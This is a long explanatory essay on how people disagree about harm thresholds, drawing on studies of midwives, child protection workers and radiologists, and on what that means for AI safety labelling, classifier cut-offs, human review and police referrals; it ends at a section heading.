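# Inconsistency in human judgments of harm thresholds and its effect on AI oversight

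## What a harm threshold is and where AI oversight relies on one

A harm threshold is how severe or likely harm must be before someone should act, according to a person's judgment or a policy. Social workers, doctors and police officers apply them every day, usually without writing them down. AI companies also apply them when they decide what a model may output, which conversations an employee should read and when to call the police.

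A midwife in a small maternity unit in rural Scotland is caring for a woman whose labour has slowed, though everyone expected a straightforward birth. The unit has no surgeon, and the nearest hospital with one is a long drive away. The midwife could send her there, but the journey is distressing and carries its own risks for mother and baby. Two equally experienced midwives can read the same notes with care and still disagree about whether to call an ambulance or wait.

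A midwife deciding whether to transfer a woman in labour must judge how severe or likely the harm is, and whether that is enough to act on. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* (Cheyne, Tucker and colleagues, 2012) separates these two questions using the General Assessment and Decision Making model, which researchers also use in child protection. The midwife's assessment is her judgment of how severe or likely the harm is, and it does not commit her to acting. Her threshold is the amount of risk she will tolerate before she acts. If the assessment is above the threshold, she transfers the woman.

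Suppose two midwives score the risk of a labour from 0 to 100, and each calls an ambulance if the score reaches her threshold. If both score the labour at 60, but one has a threshold of 50 and the other 70, only the first calls. Only one would also call if both had a threshold of 60 but one scored the labour at 50 and the other at 70. Someone who sees only whether each midwife called can't tell whether they disagreed about the risk or the threshold.

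Researchers can rarely tell from real cases which kind of disagreement they are seeing, because no two labours are alike and each midwife sees different women. They therefore run vignette studies, in which many people judge the same written case descriptions. Cheyne and colleagues randomly varied the details between descriptions and asked each participant for both a risk score and a decision on whether to transfer, so that they could compare the two. The method's obvious weakness is that participants don't feel the stress of a real labour. A rater is anyone who scores or labels cases, such as a midwife scoring labours on paper or a contractor labelling a chatbot's output.

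*A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* (Sheldrick, Breuer and colleagues, 2016) defines a threshold as the point at which the costs and benefits of acting look evenly balanced to the person deciding. No external standard sets this point. A midwife who believes that slow labours usually end badly will act at a lower risk than one who believes they mostly resolve on their own. In child protection, *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems* (Vis, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2022) attributes the threshold to the social worker's views, experience and knowledge, and adds that agency routines and the capacity of other services shape what the worker then does.

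It is less clear how stable a person's threshold is. Cheyne and colleagues treat it as relatively fixed from case to case. In Sheldrick and colleagues' model, it drifts. A doctor who learns of a child they should have referred regrets it and refers more readily afterwards, while a doctor who regrets needless referrals refers less readily. If the thresholds of people who label AI outputs also drift in this way, the same person could label the same text differently in January and June without any change in the instructions.

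### Why a lower threshold is not automatically safer

Someone deciding whether to act can miss a case that needed action or raise a false alarm by acting on one that did not. Medicine calls these errors false negatives and false positives. A miss in a labour ward can be catastrophic, but a low threshold for acting is not always safer, because false alarms also hurt people. Even a necessary transfer to hospital puts a woman through the journey while she is in labour. Sometimes nobody can tell, even afterwards, whether a transfer was necessary, so false alarms are easy to undercount.

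School monitoring software is a harsher example. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account. The software flagged it, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A 2023 state law requires immediate reporting of any threat of mass violence against a school, which sets a very low threshold. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, say that the same software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they are right, a higher threshold might have missed some of those threats.

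For a given quality of assessment, moving the threshold only trades missed harms for false alarms, or the reverse. The rarer the harm, the more false alarms there are for each harm caught. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built a content filter, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, or 400 in a million. A filter that caught all 400 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 26 would be right. Lowering that filter's threshold would add false alarms without catching any more self-harm prompts.

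### The steps of AI oversight

Overseeing an AI system requires this judgment at several points, and different people make it each time. The first point is the written policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, whose current version took effect on 20 November 2026, are meant to "set a reasonable bar for acceptable use", and the people who draft such documents decide how high the bar is. They have to make fine distinctions. In their hate category, Markov and colleagues counted derogatory stereotypes as undesired content and calls for violence as a more severe form of it, but allowed neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted for commentary. Another team could reasonably have drawn the line at calls for violence.

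Raters then apply the policy by deciding whether each text crosses the harm threshold, and the recorded decision is a safety label. Where the instructions are imprecise, raters use their own thresholds. To limit this, Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions on ambiguous cases and on labels where outside raters and internal auditors disagreed. They then rewrote the instructions with more examples and clearer definitions, which in effect moved part of the judgment from the raters to the people writing the instructions.

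The model trained on these labels may be a safety classifier, which flags or blocks harmful content, or a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) points out that developers also use such labels to evaluate their models, so the raters' threshold can affect both training and evaluation. The development team makes the threshold judgment here, because it must decide what to do when raters disagree. Usually it takes a majority vote. If two out of three raters call a text safe, it is labeled safe, and the label does not record the third rater's lower threshold.

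Some newer classifiers reason directly from the text of a policy instead. OpenAI released two of them in October 2025, though its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advises that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may still be better for complex risks. The newer classifiers still depend on a human threshold, because people write the policy and decide which answers are right when testing the classifier.

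A classifier gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the system flags or blocks it. With Google's Gemini models, that person is often the developer who builds on them. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the developer can block few, some or most of the texts that might be unsafe, and the adjustable filters are off by default in recent models. These filters use only the probability that a text is unsafe, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would think the slashing more severe. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for cloud customers, describes separate scores for probability and severity and a default method that uses both. Two developers who both block only "high" scores could therefore be applying different harm thresholds.

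Other teams pick the cut-off by experiment. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that compares each new post with a library of cases that human moderators have labelled. Its designers chose how close a match had to be by checking how many violations each candidate cut-off caught and how many safe posts it wrongly flagged. Even with these results, somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each violation caught.

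A person then reviews what the system has flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They decide whether it breaks the company's policies or suggests that the user may commit violence, and whether to pass it on or dismiss it. Severity matters again when the company chooses a penalty. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists penalties ranging from a warning to the loss of the account.

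*CoPE* (2025) explains that frontline reviewers on large platforms are mostly not allowed to use discretion. They follow rules that policy teams write to be as black and white as possible, and the escalation teams who can weigh edge cases are too slow to see more than a tiny fraction of decisions. Such rules set the threshold for reviewers, who must still judge whether a given message is a threat. At least at OpenAI, users can appeal if they think the reviewer judged wrongly. Appeals can correct false alarms but not misses, because users don't appeal when no action has been taken against them.

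Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority. If that authority is outside the organisation, such as the police, the escalation is called a referral. At OpenAI, a case with signs of serious real-world harm gets a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Investigators still have to decide what is credible, and OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because a user who is planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

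The kind of harm matters as well as its likelihood. OpenAI stated in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might refer cases to law enforcement if they involved an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell from the figure whether the threshold is high or low. The officer who receives a referral then makes a new assessment and applies their own threshold.

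Reviewers can dismiss the classifier's false alarms but cannot catch the harmful conversations it misses, because they see only what it flags. It therefore makes sense to flag at a low threshold and refer at a high one, provided that the company has enough reviewers to read the flagged conversations.

### Three reasons for disagreement

Two people may decide the same case differently because they disagree about the facts, apply different thresholds, or disagree about what counts as harm. The Tennessee girl's message could divide school officials in any of these ways. One official might read it as a plan and another as a stupid joke. Two others might agree that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance she meant it, but disagree about whether that justifies calling the police. And two who are certain she was joking might disagree about whether a joke about killing an ethnic group is itself a harm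 that calls for a response.

The model that Cheyne and colleagues used includes only differences in assessment and threshold. That seems reasonable in a labour ward, where everyone agrees that the harm to avoid is injury to the mother or baby. Nobody can assume such agreement about AI outputs. Oesterling and colleagues argue that raters hold genuinely different views of harm, shaped by culture, identity and values.

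They also name two more mundane sources of conflicting labels. Raters sometimes misunderstand the task. Many safety datasets contain a user's question and the model's answer but only one label, so two raters who agree may still give different labels because one judges the answer and the other judges the whole exchange. Policies can also be vague. A ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some in a lesson, so raters have to guess, and their guesses will differ.

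The remedy for inconsistent judgments depends on their cause. People who read the facts differently may need better information, more time or more training. None of these will resolve a disagreement between two midwives who both score a labour at 60 if one acts at 50 and the other at 70. Sheldrick and colleagues make a similar point about screening questionnaires, which can improve a doctor's assessment of a child without changing the threshold for referral, unless they also change how the doctor sees the benefits and drawbacks of referral. When thresholds differ, someone with authority needs to set a common one and say how many false alarms the organisation will accept to avoid one miss. If people disagree about what harm is, better instructions can tell them whose view to apply, but someone has to choose that view first.

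Oesterling and colleagues concede that an ambiguous policy is often hard to distinguish from a conflict of values, because clarifying the wording tends to require a moral choice. A team that rewrites its labelling guide to settle a disagreement between raters may take a side in a moral dispute while believing it has only clarified the language.

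## How disagreement about thresholds is measured

Decisions alone don't show whether people differ in their assessments or their thresholds, so researchers need a model of how people decide and a way to estimate its parts.

### Separating skill from willingness to act

In Len Dalgleish's General Assessment and Decision Making model, the facts of a case affect the assessment but not the threshold. Vis and colleagues found some support for this in 883 Norwegian child welfare files. They had expected social workers to confirm concerns about a parent's substance abuse or mental illness more readily if the child was young or the parent single, but they found no such effect. This support is limited, because not finding an effect doesn't show that there is none.

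Signal detection theory expresses the model in numbers. Psychologists first used it to study how well people pick out a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background clutter. The evidence of harm varies in strength from case to case, and a person acts on every case where it exceeds their own cut-off. Harmful cases tend to show stronger evidence than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly.

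Researchers then calculate the share of harmful cases the person acted on and the share of harmless cases they acted on. They use these two rates to calculate the person's ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones and the position of their cut-off for acting. Ability is measured as the distance between the typical harmful case and the typical harmless case as that person sees them. Someone who acts on every case catches all the harmful ones but shows no ability by this measure, because they also act on all the harmless ones.

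The calculation only works if the researchers know which cases called for action. Cheyne and colleagues wrote 72 vignettes about a slow labour, each with a risk level for each of ten factors, such as the baby's condition and the available transport, and counted the half with high overall risk as cases for transfer. The 122 midwives and 12 obstetricians who took part gave similar risk scores on average, whatever type of unit they worked in, and the groups had similar average ability. But their transfer decisions varied widely. Midwives in units far from specialist care transferred 60% of the women, compared with 46% for midwives closer to it. Among midwives in one group of distant units, one transferred 25% and another 93%. The obstetricians' transfer rates ranged from 1% to 96%.

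Cheyne and colleagues conclude that the variation lies mainly in thresholds. This is convincing for the groups but less so for individual midwives. Their ability ranged from 0.08, hardly better than guessing, to 2.48, so some of the difference between any two midwives could well come from skill.

Signal detection theory also models a person who sees a case once and then decides. *Threshold Decisions in Social Work* discusses it alongside "tipping point" theory, in which evidence accumulates until the person acts. Tipping point theory seems to fit a social worker who visits a family for months better than a reviewer who reads one flagged conversation.

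### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose a case has probability p of being harmful. A reviewer who acts will be raising a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C(miss). The two are equal when p reaches

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

and above that point acting is cheaper. This is the point of balance by which Sheldrick and colleagues define a threshold. If both errors are equally costly, the reviewer should act at 50%. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, they should act at 10%, even though nine out of ten cases right at that threshold will turn out to be harmless.

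The formula leaves out the burden of acting correctly, such as the ambulance journey of a woman who did need the hospital. This can be included by subtracting it from the harm of a miss, since acting only saves the difference. Someone must also decide how many needless police visits are as bad as one missed attack, which is harder, and few organisations write such a number down.

### Two reviewers with the same evidence

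In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flagged conversations, 100 are harmful. Each conversation has an evidence score. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 0 for harmless conversations, a mean of 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Two reviewers see the same scores, but Reviewer A acts on anything above 0.5 and Reviewer B on anything above 1.5.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
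|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 93 | 69 |
| Misses | 7 | 31 |
| False alarms | 278 | 60 |
| Total acted on | 371 | 129 |

The two reviewers disagree about 242 conversations, 24 harmful and 218 harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers are equally skilled, with an ability of 2 each, and they read every conversation identically, so their disagreement comes from their different thresholds. Kappa alone doesn't show this, and someone who saw only that figure might send both reviewers for training.

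The cut-offs imply very different views of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A conversation at A's cut-off of 0.5 has a 4% chance of being harmful, and one at B's cut-off of 1.5 has a 23% chance. A therefore acts as if a miss were about 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and B as if it were about three times as bad. If a miss is in fact nine times as bad, the best cut-off is 1.0, and A and B are equally far from it. Each reviewer's errors are then as bad in total as about 340 false alarms, compared with 286 for a reviewer at 1.0.

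A and B could also have the same values but disagree about how common harm is. Suppose both think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but A believes that 23% of flagged conversations are harmful and B believes that only 4% are. Each would then choose exactly the cut-off they have now, and a decent estimate of the true rate could settle their disagreement. The cut-off measured in signal detection theory therefore depends on both a person's values and their beliefs about how often harm occurs. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask for probabilities as well as decisions.

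### Bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein take a different approach in their 2021 book *Noise*. They start from the errors in people's judgments and ask how much of the total comes from each source. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, explain the approach to cancer doctors who plan radiotherapy. Bias is the average error, as when every doctor draws the edge of a tumour too small. Noise is the spread, as when some draw it too small and others too large. The two combine as squares:

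mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The noise across a whole group of raters, or system noise, splits in the same way:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

A doctor who always draws larger outlines than a colleague contributes level noise. A doctor who does so only for certain kinds of tumour contributes pattern noise. A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Three raters score three cases for risk, from 0 to 100:

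| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Rater Y | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Rater Z | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Average | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

Level noise is the standard deviation of the raters' averages (40, 50 and 60), which is 8.2. Level noise alone would put X ten points below the average on every case and Z ten points above. But X matches the others on case 1 and is 20 points below the average on case 2. Pattern noise measures such departures from the expected gap, and it is also 8.2. System noise is the square root of the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise, which is 11.5. If the correct scores were 20, 40 and 60, the ratings would also have a bias of ten points.

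A manager could remove the level noise by adding ten points to X's scores and subtracting ten from Z's. The pattern noise would remain, and the raters would now disagree about case 1, which they had all scored 30. Averaging several raters' scores reduces both kinds of noise but not bias.

Researchers can calculate noise without knowing the correct scores, as long as several people judge the same cases. This makes a noise audit feasible in fields where the correct answer is never known, and researchers have used the method to estimate noise among Norwegian child protection workers. Because the audit doesn't compare judgments with correct scores, an organisation can pass it even if its staff are all wrong in the same direction.

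Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, caused by factors such as tiredness or time pressure. Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise. Measuring it, and separating it from a person's stable tendencies, requires showing people the same case twice, as Cheyne and colleagues did with 18 of their vignettes. The correlation between each participant's two sets of scores averaged 0.59, so the individual midwives' and obstetricians' judgments varied a fair amount.

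Pattern noise is also easy to miscalculate. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, point out that one formula for it, the standard deviation of the cases' average labels, isn't zero when everyone agrees. If all raters call the same 60 of 100 sentences plausible and the other 40 implausible, the formula gives 0.49. They propose measuring how much the raters' disagreement varies between sentences, but their formula as written would give zero if every sentence split the raters evenly. Subtracting the square of level noise from the square of system noise avoids both problems, although the result will include any occasion noise.

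Auditing only yes-or-no decisions can make level noise look like pattern noise. Reviewers A and B differ only in their cut-offs, but because they agree on the clear cases and disagree on the middling ones, the gap between their decisions changes from case to case, and about three quarters of their squared noise is counted as pattern noise. The organisation might conclude that its reviewers have idiosyncratic views of particular conversations, when they only need a common cut-off. Collecting scores along with decisions would prevent this mistake.

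### What the agreement statistics measure

Medical researchers studied noise long before the book gave it that name. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* links it to two older terms: inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between people, and intra-rater reliability, which is one person's consistency over time. Researchers commonly use several statistics to measure reliability, and these can give very different impressions of the same data.

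Percent agreement is the simplest measure. Before analysing their files, Vis and colleagues had two researchers code 20 cases independently and found average agreement of 86.9%. They then dropped three unreliable items from the form, rewrote ten others, and reached 90.8% on a further 42 cases. But people often agree by chance. About 18% of the 883 reports concerned parental substance abuse, and two coders who each ticked that box at random for 18% of the files would agree on about 70% of them.

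Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewers A and B agree on 76% of conversations. Given how often each of them acts, they would agree on about 60% by chance, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits labelling projects because it allows any number of raters, allows raters to skip cases, and can count a disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" as smaller than one between "mild" and "extreme". For A and B, alpha is 0.36. This is lower than kappa because alpha pools both reviewers' decisions to calculate chance disagreement, whereas kappa uses each reviewer's own rate of acting. Kappa therefore partly adjusts for the difference between those rates, which is the difference someone studying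 thresholds wants to measure.

#### Rare harms

Kappa and alpha both depend on how common the harm is. If A and B judge as before and only the mix of conversations changes, they still agree on 76% of conversations, but kappa falls from 0.54 when half are harmful to 0.40 when one in ten is, and to 0.28 when one in a thousand is.

In one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative although the raters agree on most cases. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this kind of result the prevalence paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. AI safety data are often far above that level. In the sample that Markov and colleagues described, 99.96% of prompts had nothing to do with self-harm.

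The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, an alternative to kappa that has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. When nearly all cases fall into one category, estimated chance agreement is close to 100% under kappa, which leaves raters little room to do better than chance, but close to zero under AC1. AC2 extends the method to ordered scales, such as a severity rating from 1 to 5, and gives partial credit when ratings are close.

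The choice of agreement statistic can change how reliable a set of ratings appears. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians judged whether patients had schizoid personality disorder and agreed in 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565, and AC1 for the same pair was 0.757. A popular scale labels the first value "moderate" agreement and the second "substantial". But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale was meant for kappa and doesn't apply to AC1, so the change in label means little.

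The higher coefficient is not always the fairer one. Suppose two raters each flag 20 texts out of 1,000 but have only five in common. They agree on 97% of all the texts, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.97, but they agree on only five of the 35 texts that at least one of them flagged. If the purpose is to find harmful texts, kappa seems to reflect their agreement much more accurately. Publishing the raw counts alongside any coefficient would let readers judge for themselves.

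#### A narrow range of cases

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures agreement on scores. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out a common version, which treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the case, an effect of the rater and a remainder. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between cases. The variance between raters is level noise squared, and the variance of the remainder is pattern noise squared, including any occasion noise.

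Some versions of the ICC measure only consistency and ignore the variance between raters. If one midwife always scores labours 20 points higher than another, their consistency is perfect. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for ranking cases, but selecting every case above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. If both midwives call an ambulance for any score above 60, the higher-scoring one will call many more. A study of harm thresholds that reports only consistency therefore omits level noise, the differences between raters' average scores.

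Because the ICC is the share of total variance that comes from real differences between cases, it also falls when the cases are alike. If the cases' true risk has a standard deviation of 20 points and the raters' noise has a standard deviation of 10, the ICC is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.80. If the same raters, with the same noise, judge only borderline cases whose true risk has a standard deviation of 5, the ICC drops to 0.20. Conversely, *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that researchers can raise the ICC of a brain scan by recruiting people of more varied ages.

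*Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an overall ICC of 0.153 between two AI raters that scored four language models on written clinical cases. For one model, which both raters placed near the top of the scale, the ICC was −0.123, partly because the scores hardly varied and partly, it seems, because the raters interpreted the scoring criteria differently. An escalation team that receives only hard cases should also expect a low ICC, however careful its members are, because its scores will fall in a narrow range. It would therefore be unfair to compare its ICC with that of frontline reviewers.

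### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

None of these coefficients separates skill from thresholds. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates the two using real decisions on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US Veterans Health Administration's hospitals. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on who is available when the patient arrives, so over many cases each radiologist should see a similar mix of patients. The match wasn't perfect across all hospitals, but the main results held in a subset where it was very close.

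For each radiologist, Chan and colleagues calculated the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia and the share missed, meaning patients who went home undiagnosed but returned within ten days and were diagnosed then. They could not count false alarms, because once patients have taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

A patient's chance of a diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnoses and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of a missed diagnosis was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile for misses and 1.8% with one at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more. Differences in caution alone can't explain this, because a lower cut-off only adds diagnoses, which would reduce misses. If two radiologists have similar patients, one who both diagnoses more and misses more must be less skilled. The same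 is true of one who diagnoses two percentage points fewer patients than a colleague but misses three points more, because two fewer diagnoses per hundred patients can cause at most two extra misses.

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which radiologists differ in both skill and preferences. They measured skill as the correlation between what the radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition, which ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Preferences varied less. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, and this ratio ranged from 5.60 to 7.91 between the same percentiles. These ratios imply thresholds between about 11% and 15%. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the finding that radiologists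 who diagnose more also miss more.

Less skilled radiologists diagnose more pneumonia. A miss is much worse than a false alarm, so someone who can't read the image clearly has good reason to diagnose pneumonia when in doubt. In an adapted version of the two-reviewer example, one reviewer has an ability of 2 and the other an ability of 1, and both act when the chance of harm reaches 10%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, the better reviewer acts on 227 and misses 16 harmful ones. The weaker reviewer acts on 347 and misses 31. A manager who looked only at how many conversations each reviewer acted on would wrongly conclude that the weaker one had a lower harm threshold. If the manager then ordered the weaker reviewer to act on only 227, that reviewer would miss 45 harmful ones.

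Chan and colleagues warn of the same danger in medicine, where making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off. Improving skill would do much more good. They suspect that skill matters in bail courts too. In one study they cite, more lenient judges were associated with about as much extra crime as if they had picked the additional defendants to release at random.

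Disagreement among the radiologists seems to come from differences in skill, and disagreement among the Scottish midwives from differences in thresholds. This contrast may be partly due to the vignettes. Cheyne and colleagues gave the midwives a risk level for each factor, so much of the work of finding the evidence was already done, whereas a radiologist has to spot the shadow on the lung. Vignette studies of this kind may therefore understate differences in skill. A reviewer who has to find the one alarming remark in a long conversation is probably more like the radiologist.

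Rates of action can also differ because people receive different cases. Suppose the better reviewer keeps the same cut-off but works a shift in which 200 of the 1,000 conversations are harmful instead of 100. The number they act on rises from 227 to 295. Unless an organisation assigns cases more or less at random, differences between its reviewers' totals may reflect which cases they received more than how they judge cases.

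Equal rates don't prove agreement either. In the simulations in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, random variation in individual decisions cancelled out over many encounters, so the overall results looked stable even though the individual decisions were not. Two reviewers who each act on 200 of the same 1,000 conversations may have chosen almost entirely different ones, and nobody could tell from their monthly totals.

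## Child protection workers judging the same cases

Child protection workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, whether the family needs help and, in the worst cases, whether to ask a court to remove the child. Researchers in several countries have given many workers the same written case and compared their answers. The workers often disagree, most of all about cases of moderate severity and reports that contain little information.

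### Forty-nine workers, ten families

*Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making* (Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo, 2025) asked 49 Norwegian child welfare workers to read ten invented cases. Three agency heads helped write the cases and agreed they were realistic. One case was a long account of a caseworker's suspicions of violence, and another was a brief report from a kindergarten about a child's worrying behaviour. Each worker independently scored the quality of care in each family from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care).

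The inter-rater reliability of these scores was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.60. The researchers used Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit when two scores are close, so small differences between workers' scores don't explain the low figure. Histograms showed that agreement varied greatly between cases. For some families, the scores were spread almost as if workers had picked at random from the nine points. Nordmo and colleagues suggest that a report with hardly any content gives workers nothing to base a judgment on. A second survey six months later, in which 44 workers rated separate areas of concern instead of overall care, produced a similar reliability of 0.54.

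Level noise made up 24.7% of the noise in the first survey. Its share of all the variation in the scores was smaller, because that variation also includes real differences between the ten families. The 24.7% figure is probably too high, because it comes from each worker's average over ten cases, and the variance of those averages still includes about a tenth of the squared pattern noise. Even if all workers were equally strict, the calculation would give about 10%. Correcting for this reduces level noise to roughly 16% of the noise.

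Most of the disagreement was therefore pattern noise. A worker who was harsher than a colleague about one family was often more lenient about another. Even if a manager perfectly corrected for each worker's overall strictness or leniency, the typical spread of scores for a family would shrink by at most 13%.

Nordmo and colleagues think the level noise suggests that workers have different thresholds for unsafe parenting. But a worker who gives every family a low care score may still be slow to act. The survey also asked whether the service should open an investigation, which could have helped to separate workers' assessments from their thresholds for acting, but the published results cover only the care scores.

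A larger Swiss study, *(Dis)Agreement Among Professionals on Child Protection Assessments in Cases of Neglect* (Gautschi, 2022), surveyed 543 professionals from 159 organisations. Each judged three of 54 versions of a case in which a single mother was suspected of neglecting her toddler. The versions differed in seven details. The professionals rated both the risk to the child and how likely they were to recommend a placement outside the home. Differences between the cases explained about a third of the variation in risk scores (intraclass correlation 0.32) and a quarter of the variation in recommendations (0.24).

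These figures aren't comparable with the Norwegian one, which looks better, because AC2 and the intraclass correlation are different statistics. The Swiss cases were also all versions of one story, which tends to lower the correlation. We would expect lower agreement on placement if people with different assessments also apply different thresholds, but the two questions used different scales, which may have contributed.

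More severe details tended to increase the spread of the Swiss risk scores but reduce the spread of the placement recommendations. Perhaps a bad enough case exceeds nearly everyone's threshold, so people recommend the same thing even if they still disagree about how bad it is. Agreement was highest when all the details of a case pointed the same way. Gibbs, Coughlan and colleagues (2024) similarly report in *Social Workers' Perceptions of the Nature of Child Neglect*, a review of 50 articles, that agreement was lowest on questions such as how much supervision a child needs at a given age and on cases that an expert had classed as moderate harm, falling as low as 16%.

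### The same facts, weighed differently

To learn why workers disagree, which scores alone don't explain, Mosteiro, Beloki and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensions for argument and variability in child protection decision-making*, asked 181 professionals in the Basque Country to judge the same case and give their reasons. The case involved a neglected six-year-old girl whose mother said she was willing to cooperate. Of the professionals, 62% would have kept the girl with her family and 38% would have removed her. Two of them picked at random would disagree 47% of the time, close to the maximum of about 50% for a yes-or-no question. Inexperience can't explain much of this disagreement, since nine in ten had worked in child protection for at least six years.

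Both groups gave the same kinds of reasons but interpreted the facts differently. Most thought the girl's situation was serious, but those who would remove her considered it urgent, while those who would not said the abuse was unproven or the danger was not imminent. Some saw the mother's offer to cooperate as a good starting point, while others saw it as an attempt to avoid losing her daughter. The family had never received professional help. One side saw this as a reason to try it, and the other saw it as a sign that the problems had become chronic.

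These are mostly differences in assessment, but some answers also revealed different thresholds. One professional wrote that, when in doubt, they protected children by separating them from their families. Another leaned towards keeping the family together even when in doubt. Mosteiro and colleagues connect such differences to beliefs about what removal does to a child. Someone who thinks removal is devastating sees a false alarm as very harmful, so they need to be more certain before they act. But the professionals gave their reasons after choosing, so some reasons may be justifications for a choice they had made on other grounds. Because everyone judged only one case, the study also can't show whether the 38% would be stricter about other families.

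Emily Keddell's *Comparing Risk-Averse and Risk-Friendly Practitioners in Child Welfare Decision-Making* (2017) found a similar pattern among 67 child welfare social workers in New Zealand. Risk-averse and risk-friendly workers described the risks and the sources of safety in much the same way, but the risk-averse workers thought the children were less safe and expected more harm if nobody intervened. They were also more certain of their conclusions, even when they had little information. They tended to explain the family's problems through the parents' past traumas, while the risk-friendly workers paid more attention to present difficulties. Much of the difference between the groups was in their assessments rather than in their thresholds for acting.

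People who assess harm differently may still make the same decision if their thresholds also differ. In a study that may be an example, *Risk perceptions and experience in child protection decision-making*, Wilkins and Keddell (2024) showed 65 social work students in Wales and New Zealand a case that became more serious in four stages. It began with a school's concerns about neglect and two police visits for domestic violence. By the end, school staff had seen the mother hit her children, who said that she also hit them at home. In the early stages, the Welsh students expected less harm than the New Zealanders but were more likely to say that the case met the threshold for statutory (state) intervention, which suggests that their threshold may have been lower.

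The evidence for this is weak. Only 25 of the students were Welsh. Of the four questions compared at the first stage, only the one about future harm showed a statistically significant difference between the countries, and the one about the threshold did not. The result for harm is also doubtful, because the paper gives averages of 3.58 and 3.73 but reports a difference of 0.43 between them. The broad similarity between the countries is a safer finding. Most of the differences had disappeared by the last stage.

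### One family in four countries

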